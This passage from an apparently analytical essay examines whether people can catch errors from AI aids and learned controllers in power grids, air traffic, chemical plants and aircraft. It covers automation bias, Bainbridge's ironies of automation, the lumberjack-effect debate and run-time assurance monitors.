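In an invented example, an alarm sounds at 14:00, warning that a power line will disconnect at 14:20 unless the operator acts. Reducing a power station's output takes 15 minutes, so the operator must decide by 14:05. Switching takes two minutes and can wait until 14:18. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the operator has time to check the switching plan but not the change at the power station. The faster remedy may therefore be the better choice even if it costs more, because it leaves time for a check.

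Researchers are also developing assistants for these emergencies. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) presents a demonstrator that shows an operator several actions and the simulated effect of each. In simulation, the demonstrator did better than a method that only changed the output of power stations. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe another proposal, in which the software alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low. This would give the operator more time to take over, if that confidence is well calibrated.

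### What makes review workable

A simulation lets reviewers check a plan's consequences before committing to it. It is most useful when it is unlikely to make the same errors as the planner. If one learned model both proposed a switching plan and predicted its effects, a single error could make a bad plan look good. Grid operators can avoid this by testing the plan with the physical equations of power flow. But even a correct calculation gives the wrong answer if it relies on a wrong wind power forecast. Predicting the paths of aircraft is harder still, because the software may not know what a pilot intends to do. After a telemetry alarm, mission controllers need some idea of the cause before they can simulate anything, although they may then be able to test a remedy.

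A pause before execution gives people time to use what the simulation shows. Mars rover operations have this pause built in, because the rover does nothing new until the engineers send the commands. A grid operator can also hold back a plan, but the power line keeps heating in the meantime. In DLR's earlier experiment, the tool that accepted requests from neighbouring sectors did so without a pause. This may be reasonable for routine requests, but the controller could discover a mistake only afterwards.

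Pham, Ali and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that an explanation can improve the decision at hand when people have time to study it. In an urgent situation, people mostly need to see what the system is currently doing, and explanations mainly help them understand the system better the next time.

A safe state to return to helps when people reject a plan or discover an error too late. A rover can usually stop and wait. Many spacecraft have a safe mode, in which they switch off non-essential equipment, turn their solar panels towards the Sun and wait for instructions. A train can also stop, but it may then block other trains and spread delays across the network.

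Stopping is not always safe. In a power grid, disconnecting an overloaded line protects the line but may endanger the rest of the system. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical automated port that loses its connection to its human supervisors while several container ships are approaching. If the software stops all docking, ships queue and waste fuel, but if it keeps to the old schedule, it may ignore worsening weather or a ship with an emergency. The paper suggests letting the software take over temporarily and keep a record for the supervisors, but this gives the software more authority just when nobody can check it.

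Aircraft in flight can't stop, so the fallback for a digital air traffic controller is a human who takes over its work. Mussi and colleagues recommend that AI systems in control rooms warn operators clearly when they fail and allow a return to manual control. These measures help only if the operator can handle the extra work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sector's declared capacity is 40 aircraft for two human controllers, or 20 each. At 125% of capacity, it holds 50. If the digital controller handles half of them, the human has 25, a manageable increase. If the digital controller then fails, the human has all 50, two and a half times a normal share. Keeping traffic low enough for one person to manage alone would remove this danger, but it would also remove the extra capacity. A second controller on standby could help, but would first need time to understand the traffic.

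## Whether people catch an aid's mistakes

Simulations, pauses and safe fallbacks give people a chance to catch a bad plan. The second premise of the usual view is that people use that chance well. How well they use it determines c, the share of dangerous errors caught, in the first section's formula for harm.

Research on automation gives several reasons why c might be low even when people have plenty of time. Much of it predates today's AI, but it deals with how people behave around machines that are usually right, which include good learned aids.

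### Bias, complacency and being out of the loop

An AI tool in a power-grid control room might suggest a switching plan that would overload a line. The operator has time to check the plan, but things can still go wrong in different ways.

- **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough checking. The operator sees a reading that shows the line close to its limit, but accepts the plan anyway because the tool recommends it.
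- **Complacency** is too little monitoring of automation that has worked well so far. The operator never looks at the reading, because the tool's plans have been sound for months.
- **The out-of-the-loop problem** is the loss of awareness and skill in people who supervise a task but no longer do it. The operator notices that the plan is bad and rejects it, but has not planned any switching by hand for a year and cannot find a better plan in time.

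Researchers do not always separate these terms this clearly, but the differences matter for design. A more prominent reading might help a complacent operator, but it would do little for a biased operator, who has already seen the reading, and nothing for an operator who is out of practice.

Operators often come to rely too much on an aid that works well for a long time before its first failure, a pattern Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey discussed in a 2010 review. This makes a good aid harder to supervise than a mediocre one. If one suggestion in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and an operator handles 20 a day, a bad one comes up about once every 50 working days. By then, the operator has seen hundreds of good suggestions and may have little reason to expect a bad one.

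### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem is by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar process industries. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the human operator's job harder. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest. Usually this means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.
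2. Manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one.
3. Knowledge fades too. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they once ran it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience.
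4. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Those who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information.
5. Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
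6. The computer has the job because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account. The person therefore can't check its decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to judge the computer's decision either.

Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". She adds that operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore require the most spending on training.

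More time helps with some of these steps but not others. A dispatcher with two hours can study the current situation before choosing a route, which largely deals with the fourth step, but cannot regain in that time a skill lost over several years.

Engineers for the Mars rover and grid operators can simulate a computer's plan, so they can judge its results without following the computer's reasoning. Bainbridge's objection is stronger where no such test exists. For example, a dispatcher who doubts a storm forecast can compare it with other forecasts, but cannot find out which is right until the weather arrives.

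Bainbridge also argued that an operator can check a computer's reasoning only if the computer uses methods the operator can follow, at a pace the operator can keep up with, even if this makes it less efficient. Operators cannot follow the methods of a neural network with thousands of weights, so they can check the advice of many learned aids only by testing its consequences or working out their own answer.

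### The lumberjack effect

Bainbridge's argument suggests that more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function, or if it took on later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties.

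Their measure of the relationship was Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Ignoring ties, it is

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

An experiment with three versions has three pairs to compare. If the more automated version does worse in all three, τ is −1. If it does worse in two and better in one, τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

| Measure | Average τ with degree of automation |
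|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after people return to manual control | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what the system is doing and what it will do next. All four averages are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, although the workload result was not statistically significant. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. People use the term "decision aid" for tools on both sides of that step, such as a map of expected storms and a tool that suggests a route.

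The results for manual control and situation awareness are weaker than the result for routine performance. About half of the experiments measured how people performed after returning to manual control. The significance tests were one-sided, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Neither result would be significant at the 5% level in the more usual two-sided test. Because τ compares only rankings, it can't show how much worse people did after a failure.

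Johnson (2025) nevertheless cites the meta-analysis as showing "clear trade-offs". The meta-analysis has considerably influenced thinking about automation, but its critics doubt that its results apply to real control rooms.

#### The objection from realistic control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have studied automation in realistic simulators for about twenty years. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who were not students. One of those four used military personnel on tasks outside their expertise.

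They add their own experiment to the four, in which licensed nuclear operators used four levels of automated procedures in a full-scope simulator, a replica of a complete control room. For routine performance, τ was 1 for airline pilots, −0.82 for the military personnel outside their expertise, and 0 for the other three groups. The nuclear operators' workload did not change with the degree of automation either, and their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

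Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation help designers much. They cite an FAA working group which found that several airlines had defined fixed levels for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations, which can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that if a theory's predictions have been poor for decades, its concepts may be wrong, and more data will not fix that.

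This is a strong argument against using the lumberjack effect to predict what will happen in a particular control room. It is much weaker evidence that professionals cope well when automation fails, because only one of the five experiments measured performance after a return to manual control. That experiment, with en route air traffic controllers, found no effect of the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the model's predictions directly, with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator. They did not find the predicted degree-of-automation (DOA) trade-offs. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limit the conclusions the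 experiment can support. On the separate complaint about usefulness, Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can answer some of the doubts.

This dispute matters less for the second premise than it may seem. The lumberjack effect concerns how performance changes as automation increases. Expert operators who show no such change could be consistently good or consistently bad at catching failures, whatever the degree of automation. To estimate c, researchers need to plant errors in an aid's advice and count how many the users catch.

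### Alarm responses in a simulated chemical plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of an AI aid's advice can change as a task gets harder. They recruited 92 volunteers to run a simulated formaldehyde plant from its control room. The volunteers' average age was 25, and most were master's students in chemical engineering. The researchers analysed results from 87 of them, in four groups of 21 to 23.

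Each group had more support than the one before. Group 1 received every alarm and used paper procedures. Group 2 also used paper, but its alarm system filtered out non-critical alarms. Group 3 had the filtered alarms and read the procedures on a screen. Group 4 had the same support as Group 3, plus an AI system that detected faults early, explained the possible consequences and listed recovery steps. These steps resembled the standard procedure but were much shorter and adapted to the situation.

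Each participant faced three faults:

- In the easiest scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- In the medium scenario, the main nitrogen supply failed. The operator had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and control a pump in the meantime to keep up the pressure.
- In the hardest scenario, a cooling system failed and alarms flooded in. The operator could not repair the fault from the control room, and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague in the plant fixed it.

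In the two easier scenarios, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the medium scenario, the AI group also adjusted more accurately and had better outcomes. But the groups' failure rates did not differ significantly in either scenario, partly because nearly everyone succeeded in the easiest one.

In the hardest scenario, the AI group acknowledged more alarms than Group 3 but was not significantly better or worse on any other measure. Only alarm filtering, the change between Group 1 and Group 2, significantly reduced failures (p = 0.034).

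Amazu and colleagues then estimated each group's chance of success with a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of each variable depends on others, and with a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The two models rank the groups differently for the hardest scenario.

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
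| 1: all alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| 2: filtered alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| 3: filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| 4: filtered alarms, on-screen procedures, AI support | 31% | 45% |

Amazu and colleagues base their main conclusion on the Bayesian network. In the hardest scenario, filtered alarms with paper procedures did better than AI support. They suggest that people may benefit from paper's familiarity and simplicity when a situation becomes very complex.

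This ranking is best treated as a hypothesis, because the researchers never compared Group 2 with Group 4 directly and the difference between them could be due to chance. If the Bayesian figures are read as actual success rates, about 12 of 23 people succeeded in Group 2 and 6 or 7 of 21 in Group 4. The difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 28 points.

The groups also differ in two ways, because Group 4 had on-screen procedures as well as the AI. In the Bayesian figures, most of the drop comes with the change from paper to screen (52% to 36%), and the rest with the AI (36% to 31%). If the ranking is right, the on-screen procedures may explain more of the drop than the AI's advice does.

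The logistic regression gives the type of support a single coefficient, as though the four groups were equal steps on a scale. Such a model tends to show a steady rise or fall from Group 1 to Group 4, so it could easily miss a dip after Group 2. Its higher figure for the AI group is therefore not good evidence that the AI helped.

Even the benefit of filtering alarms needs confirmation. The paper reports more than 90 significance tests on neighbouring groups, and about one in twenty would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance if nothing had any effect. Filtering still plausibly explains the result in the scenario flooded with alarms, and it made no significant difference to failures in the two scenarios without a flood of alarms.

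In the Bayesian analysis, participants' initial reaction time had no discernible connection with whether they failed, while the number of alarms was the best predictor of failure. An organisation that judges its AI aid by how much faster staff respond could therefore misjudge whether the aid reduces failures.

The experiment compared kinds of support and did not measure how often participants caught wrong advice, so it bears on the second premise only indirectly. If good advice helps operators little during an alarm flood, they probably have little attention left to check whether the advice is good.

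### What designers can do about it

Designers can try to help people catch more of an aid's errors by filtering out distractions, replacing its recommendation with information, asking people for their own judgement first, showing how uncertain the aid is, or making people practise without it. The evidence for these methods varies greatly.

In the chemical plant experiment, filtering distractions had the clearest measured effect on failures. In the Bayesian figures, it raised the chance of success in the hardest scenario from 22% to 52%. But an alarm filter is also an aid that can be wrong. If it hides an alarm that matters, the operator may assume that nothing is wrong because no alarm appeared, which is a form of automation bias.

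#### Information in place of a recommendation

The meta-analysis supports giving people information and letting them choose the action, since failures were most likely to cause harm once automation began selecting actions. The head-mounted display experiment described earlier also supports this, since participants made fewer errors with a wrong icon than with a wrong arrow or map.

Removing the recommendation also means that people lose its help when it is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who see a recommendation decide correctly in 98% of cases when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Given only information, they decide correctly in 95% of the cases where the recommendation would have been right and 70% of those where it would have been wrong.

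If the recommendation is wrong in 1% of cases, people who receive it make the correct decision 97.4% of the time, compared with 94.8% for people who receive only information. People do better with information alone when the recommendation is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. That threshold applies if all errors are equally serious. If a mistake made when the aid is wrong is ten times as serious as any other mistake, the threshold falls to about 1%.

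#### The person's judgement first

An aid can also withhold its advice until the person has decided. This should reduce automation bias, since people cannot defer to advice they have not seen. But it leaves open what to do when the person and the aid disagree.

In an invented example, an aid and a person working alone each answer yes or no in 100 cases. The aid is wrong in 5 cases, the person is wrong in 20, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 23 cases, with the aid wrong in 4 and the person wrong in 19. Both are wrong in one other case, so no disagreement draws attention to it.

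The 23 disagreements include four of the aid's five errors and 19 of the person's own. Someone who always keeps their first answer gets 80 cases right, while someone who always accepts the aid's answer gets 95. To do better than the aid alone, the person has to reconsider the disagreements and resolve more than 19 of the 23 (83%) correctly. That is hard for someone whose first answers were right 80% of the time, unless the second look brings new information, such as a simulation or another forecast.

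The extra work of checking an aid can also outweigh the benefit. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made the system perform worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Asking people for their own judgement first may suit a dispatcher with one difficult route to plan, but not one who gets 30 suggestions an hour.

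#### Showing uncertainty

An aid that shows its confidence in each suggestion can help people decide what to check. Suppose an operator receives 100 suggestions, of which 5 are wrong, and has time to check 20. A random 20 will include one of the wrong suggestions on average. If the aid marks the 20 suggestions with the lowest confidence, and 4 of the 5 wrong ones are among them, the operator can check those 4 in the same time.

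Marking an aid's low-confidence suggestions helps only if those suggestions are more likely to be wrong. In weather or during a fault unlike anything in its training data, the aid may be wrong but confident. The operator would then spend the available time checking the marked suggestions and leave the dangerous one unchecked. Displaying uncertainty can therefore make operators complacent about everything the aid does not mark.

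NASA recommends a broader remedy called transparency, in which the system helps people understand what it is doing. According to NASA, transparency supports situation awareness and so can reduce the greater problems that occur when highly automated systems fail. It may help operators who are complacent or out of the loop, provided they look at the display. But another display is not enough for an operator who follows the advice despite contrary evidence already on the screen.

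#### Practice without the aid

Practice is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where this is impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wants training to teach general problem-solving strategies, with practice on rare events known to the trainer but not the trainee. She thinks written procedures are inadequate for unfamiliar situations because they can't cover every case. She also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

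An AI aid that lists recovery steps could make this problem worse, because people who follow its advice get no practice working out a response. Bainbridge also expected them to react more slowly than people who generate the steps themselves. In the chemical plant study, the AI group was faster in the easier scenarios, but the comparison group was also following instructions, which were longer, so the result doesn't test Bainbridge's prediction.

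The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier suggests that unaided performance can fall after people start using an aid, but it did not test whether practice without the aid would have prevented the fall. People will also make more mistakes while practising without a good aid than they would with it. An organisation can limit the harm by scheduling practice for quiet periods, but operators who practise only on easy cases will be least prepared for the hard ones.

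Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

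## Learned controllers for attitude and course

According to the fourth premise of the usual view, people in real-time control can neither catch nor reverse a machine's errors. If so, safety depends on e, the chance that the output is dangerously wrong. For software that steers an aircraft, e is harder to estimate than for an aid that suggests routes, because each output affects all the later ones.

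### How an error grows in a closed loop

In a closed loop, the controller's output moves the vehicle, and the movement changes the next measurement, which determines the next output. An error can therefore grow while someone is still trying to understand it, whereas a route suggestion that is 30 miles too far north gets no worse while a dispatcher studies it.

A simulated balancing task shows how quickly this can happen. Mannan, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants*, used an inverted pendulum, which is balanced above its pivot like a broom on a fingertip. If θ is its angle from upright, then

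angular acceleration = 600 × sin θ degrees per second squared

The pendulum crashes when it reaches 60 degrees. If it starts at rest with a tilt of 1 degree and nobody corrects it, then by this equation the tilt stays under 3 degrees for the first half second, so the fall is barely visible. The tilt is nearly 13 degrees after one second, and the pendulum crashes half a second later.

Airliners are much more forgiving than this, although designers make some combat aircraft unstable on purpose, for agility, and rely on a computer to keep them flying. But a controller can also make a stable aircraft unstable by correcting too much. In a simplified version of the attitude loop, each correction changes the error as follows:

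new error = (1 − bK) × old error

K is the gain, and b is how far one unit of control movement turns the aircraft before the next measurement. If bK is 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, 2 and then 1. If bK is 2.5, each correction is in the correct direction but too large, so an error of 8 degrees to the left becomes 12 to the right, then 18 to the left, then 27 to the right.

### Stability margins and training data

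In this loop, errors shrink as long as bK stays between 0 and 2. If bK is normally 0.5, the control surfaces could become four times as effective before the loop became unstable. Engineers call this factor the gain margin. The force on a control surface is roughly proportional to the square of airspeed, so a gain margin of four allows the speed to double. If each correction arrives one step late, the upper limit on bK falls from 2 to 1, which reduces the gain margin from four to two.

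A learned controller's effective gain, K, varies with the combination of speed, attitude and other measurements its network receives. Engineers can measure the margin in any one situation, but there are too many situations to check them all. Training also gives them little reason to trust the gain in situations unlike those in the training data. A conventional controller can fail outside its design range too, but its designers usually know where that range ends.

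*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a harmless example of this problem in a flight test. A small aircraft's controller learned in simulation, by trial and error, to fly into a target, and each simulated attempt ended when the aircraft reached it. In real flight, the target was virtual, so the aircraft flew straight through it, which put the controller in a situation its training had never included. In three of six flights at a stationary target, the aircraft made an aggressive manoeuvre to bring the target back into view.

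The first real flights were difficult, partly because the aircraft struggled to keep a moving target in its camera's view. When an attempt failed, the researchers could not tell whether the controller or the software that located the target was at fault. With virtual targets, the controller behaved much as it had in simulation, and it also performed well in eight attempts at a moving target. The researchers considered the controller's transfer from simulation to real flight a success.

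NASA had less consistent results when it tested neural networks in a crewed aircraft from 2006 to 2008. The networks were part of an adaptive system meant to help with faults such as a damaged control surface. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that results with simulated faults ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional pilot-induced oscillations in roll. In these oscillations, the pilot's corrections are too late or too large and add to the motion they should stop. The oscillations are harder to predict when a network is changing its response at the same time, because the pilot and the network are each adapting to the other. In 2009 NASA began a new project to develop adaptive controls that were easier to understand and that engineers could validate thoroughly.

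*LeLaR* (2025) claims the first in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based attitude controller for a satellite. A satellite is a sensible place to start because, unlike an aircraft close to the ground, it can often recover after pointing the wrong way for a few minutes.

### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

A few successful flights can't show how rarely a system fails, and neither can the two Mars rover drives. Even if all 14 interception attempts had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at the 95% confidence level.

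Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate λ is below one in a billion per hour, testers need T = ln(20) / λ, or about 3 billion, failure-free hours. If λ were exactly one in a billion, the chance of seeing no failures in that time would be 5%. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop would log 8.76 million hours a year and need about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, or 540 years. If developers retrained the network to fix the fault, they would, strictly speaking, have to start the test again.

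Simulation is much faster. A million simulated aircraft flying in real time would log 3 billion hours in about four months. But if the simulator didn't model a rare kind of icing, none of those hours would include it.

Conventional software could not pass such a flight test either. Its developers instead rely on development assurance, which traces the software to its requirements step by step. According to the FAA's roadmap, this tracing fails for a network's weights. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), a NASA researcher asks what evidence would be enough to show that a learned component meets its requirements. She warns that without an answer, development becomes too expensive, adoption slows, and the risks stay unknown.

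Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE, try to supply that evidence with a structured argument in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), which covers a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. DAL A is aviation's strictest development assurance level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Their approach uses "overarching properties", which broadly require developers to show that they have specified the right behaviour, that the system behaves as specified, and that any part of it not needed for that behaviour does no unacceptable harm. Such an argument can be clearer than a long checklist, but someone still has to show that its premises are true of the network.

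### Run-time assurance

Another approach is to accept that nobody can prove the learned controller safe and to limit what it can do. Run-time assurance adds a monitor that tracks the aircraft's state, a simpler backup controller that engineers can verify, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. The learned controller flies until the aircraft gets too close to one of its limits, and then the backup takes over.

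The difficult part is deciding how close is too close. Suppose that an aircraft must never bank more than 60 degrees and is rolling at 20 degrees a second. The monitor and the switch take half a second to respond, and the aircraft rolls another 5 degrees while the backup stops the motion. All these numbers are invented. The monitor must switch at

60 − (20 × 0.5) − 5 = 45 degrees

Switching at 50 degrees would already be too late, because the aircraft would reach 65. The right angle also depends on how fast the aircraft is rolling. If the backup slows the roll by 40 degrees a second every second, the overshoot is the square of the roll rate divided by 80, which gives these results:

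| Roll rate (degrees per second) | Roll during the delay | Overshoot | Monitor must switch at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5° | 1.25° | 53.75° |
| 20 | 10° | 5° | 45° |
| 40 | 20° | 20° | 20° |

A monitor that always switched at 45 degrees would let an aircraft rolling at 40 degrees a second reach 85 degrees. If it always switched at 20 degrees to be safe, it would interrupt many ordinary turns. A good monitor therefore has to measure the roll rate as well as the bank angle. It also has to allow for sensor error. For example, if the bank reading could be 3 degrees too low, the 45-degree threshold becomes 42.

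Run-time assurance greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the learned controller needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail in one rescue in a million. An uncontained failure then happens about once in a billion hours. Engineers would still have to demonstrate the one-in-a-million figure, which takes about 3 million rescues without a failure. They can run that many in simulation, and the backup is simple enough to analyse mathematically. But the calculation assumes that the rescue system is no more likely to fail when the learned controller does. If a frozen sensor gave both false readings, uncontained failures would be far more frequent than calculated.

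Run-time assurance already has an industry standard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes how to use it around functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a report for NASA, presents it as an alternative to the usual development process. NASA has also used the approach in flight. Ancel (2024) describes a campaign in which onboard software monitored risks such as loss of control, lost navigation and nearby structures. A separate function tracked which autopilot modes were still available, ranked the options and triggered a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, either automatically or through the pilot.

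#### What a monitor cannot see

Bank angle suits run-time assurance because an aircraft can measure it directly and engineers can state a clear limit. It is much harder to write a monitor for a network that finds the runway in a camera image. To detect that the network has picked a taxiway by mistake, the monitor needs the runway's position from another source, such as satellite navigation. If it used a second vision network instead, engineers would have to assure that network too. AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, lists as an open question whether such monitors can work for all machine-learning applications, including very complex ones.

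The backup controller also needs somewhere safe to take the aircraft. Levelling the wings is usually safe at 30,000 feet, but in a valley it could fly the aircraft into a hillside. The switching rule must then account for terrain as well as bank angle, which complicates a part of the system that was meant to be simple.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which the FAA published in June 2026, finds great potential for AI in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence. The project assessed run-time assurance and contingency management, meaning plans for what the aircraft does when something goes wrong. The report still concludes that aviation needs significant advances in assurance and certification before AI can safely take on such functions. It recommends new AI-specific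 standards and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI work together. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so the report may not reflect later work such as the satellite demonstration.

### An autopilot that avoided threats by itself

Despite the reasons for caution, there is evidence that machines in the fast loop can make people safer. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) tested this at Georgia Tech, in a study reported in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. The 28 volunteers, whose average age was 23, each classified ships from a simulated surveillance aircraft while an automated pilot flew. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons.

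The volunteers flew with two versions of the automated pilot. One followed a search pattern, and the volunteer had to enter new waypoints to keep it away from enemy ships. The other also accepted waypoints, but it changed course by itself to stay out of range.

The second version used a control barrier function, which is a form of run-time assurance that adjusts the controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. Let h be the aircraft's distance from the edge of a danger zone. In simplified form, the rule is

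rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. If α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2 km from the zone may approach its edge at up to 200 metres a second. At 1 km the limit is 100 metres a second, at 500 metres it is 50, and at the edge it is zero. Among the commands that obey this rule for every ship, the computer picks the one closest to what the automated pilot was going to do anyway.

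Both versions led to almost no damage when there were few ships. With many fast ships, the aircraft took less damage when it avoided them by itself, and results varied much less between volunteers. The interquartile range of the combined score for damage and time was 0.057 points, compared with 0.163 for the other version. But the missions took longer because the aircraft flew around the danger zones.

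The barrier method failed in a few of the busiest runs. When danger zones overlapped, sometimes no command satisfied the rule for every ship. The automated pilot gave no warning and kept flying towards the enemy. The volunteers took damage unless they noticed and entered a new waypoint. Agbeyibor and colleagues acknowledge that they had no mathematical guarantee that a safe command would always exist.

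The volunteers also seemed to know less about their surroundings when the aircraft avoided ships by itself. With many ships, 44.4% of them correctly answered a question about the situation, compared with 70.3% when they had to avoid the ships themselves. Some of the difference may be due to the questions, which were not the same. In the paper's examples for the busy runs, volunteers had to say how many red targets appeared in one case, and which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships in the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the control display just as much in both cases.

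The study supports putting automation in the fast loop but provides little evidence about learned components. The aircraft avoided ships using a standard path-finding algorithm and the barrier equations, neither of which was trained on data. The study also shows that run-time assurance needs an alarm for its own failures.

### AI guidance for disoriented people

In spatial disorientation, a pilot's senses give a false impression of the aircraft's position or motion. The FAA attributes 367 fatal accidents in US general aviation between 2003 and 2021 to this disorientation. A computer that reads the instruments does not have these illusions, so it could serve as a real-time decision aid, advising a disoriented pilot which way to move the controls.

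Mannan and colleagues tested such advice on 20 people with the inverted pendulum described above. The participants saw it as a rotating disc of dots and balanced it with a joystick. At any moment, half of the dots jumped about at random, so participants could see that the disc was turning but not which way was upright. When the tilt passed 15 degrees, or 12 degrees if a separate network predicted a likely crash, an arrow showed them which way to push. A pendulum at rest at 15 degrees crashes in about 0.65 seconds, so participants could follow or ignore the arrow but had no time to evaluate it.

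The researchers first used simulated pilots, networks trained to imitate people of different abilities, to choose their assistants. The best assistant had learned from both the physics and skilled human performances. With its help, one simulated pilot's crashes in 90 seconds fell from 40 to 7. The simulated pilots accepted 80% of the advice, but the real participants followed only about 44%.

Some assistants also reduced crashes for the real participants. Assistants that had learned by trial and error initially reduced crashes more than those that had only imitated people, but participants trusted the trial-and-error assistants less and disagreed with them more often. Between sessions, the researchers retrained the assistants on cases where people had disagreed with them. Seventy percent of participants preferred the retrained version, although they followed its advice slightly less often.

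The evidence that the assistants helped people is weaker than Mannan and colleagues suggest. Only four people used each assistant in a session. To check whether practice had improved scores, the researchers compared participants' unaided attempts in the second session with their next set of attempts, and found no significant difference (p = 0.37). But participants had an AI assistant in that next set, so the test also found no significant overall benefit from the assistants before retraining.

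In *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks*, Mannan (2026) then tried a more realistic task, in which 26 people steered a simulated aircraft through waypoints. In some runs, an arrow pointed to the next waypoint. In others, a translucent "ghost plane" showed the manoeuvre a learned controller would make.

The arrow significantly increased the number of waypoints people reached. With the ghost plane, they turned less violently and strayed less from the direct path, but they flew upside down more and pushed the joystick to its limits more often. Neither kind of help significantly reduced crashes. Participants rated their trust in the arrow at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and their trust in the ghost plane at 3.7.

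The ghost plane's drawbacks probably came from its controller. When flying alone, the controller used nearly full joystick movement 75% of the time and flew upside down 16% of the time. It completed seven of nine courses this way, but a person who copies such flying half a second late may get a very different result. The arrow needed no learned controller because it only had to point to a known position.

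Mannan reports that the ghost plane helped people of intermediate skill most and often made experts perform worse. This is plausible, because an expert has less to gain and can still be distracted. But Mannan identified only four experts, based on their first unaided run. Anyone who did unusually well in that run would tend to do worse in the next one, with or without an AI.

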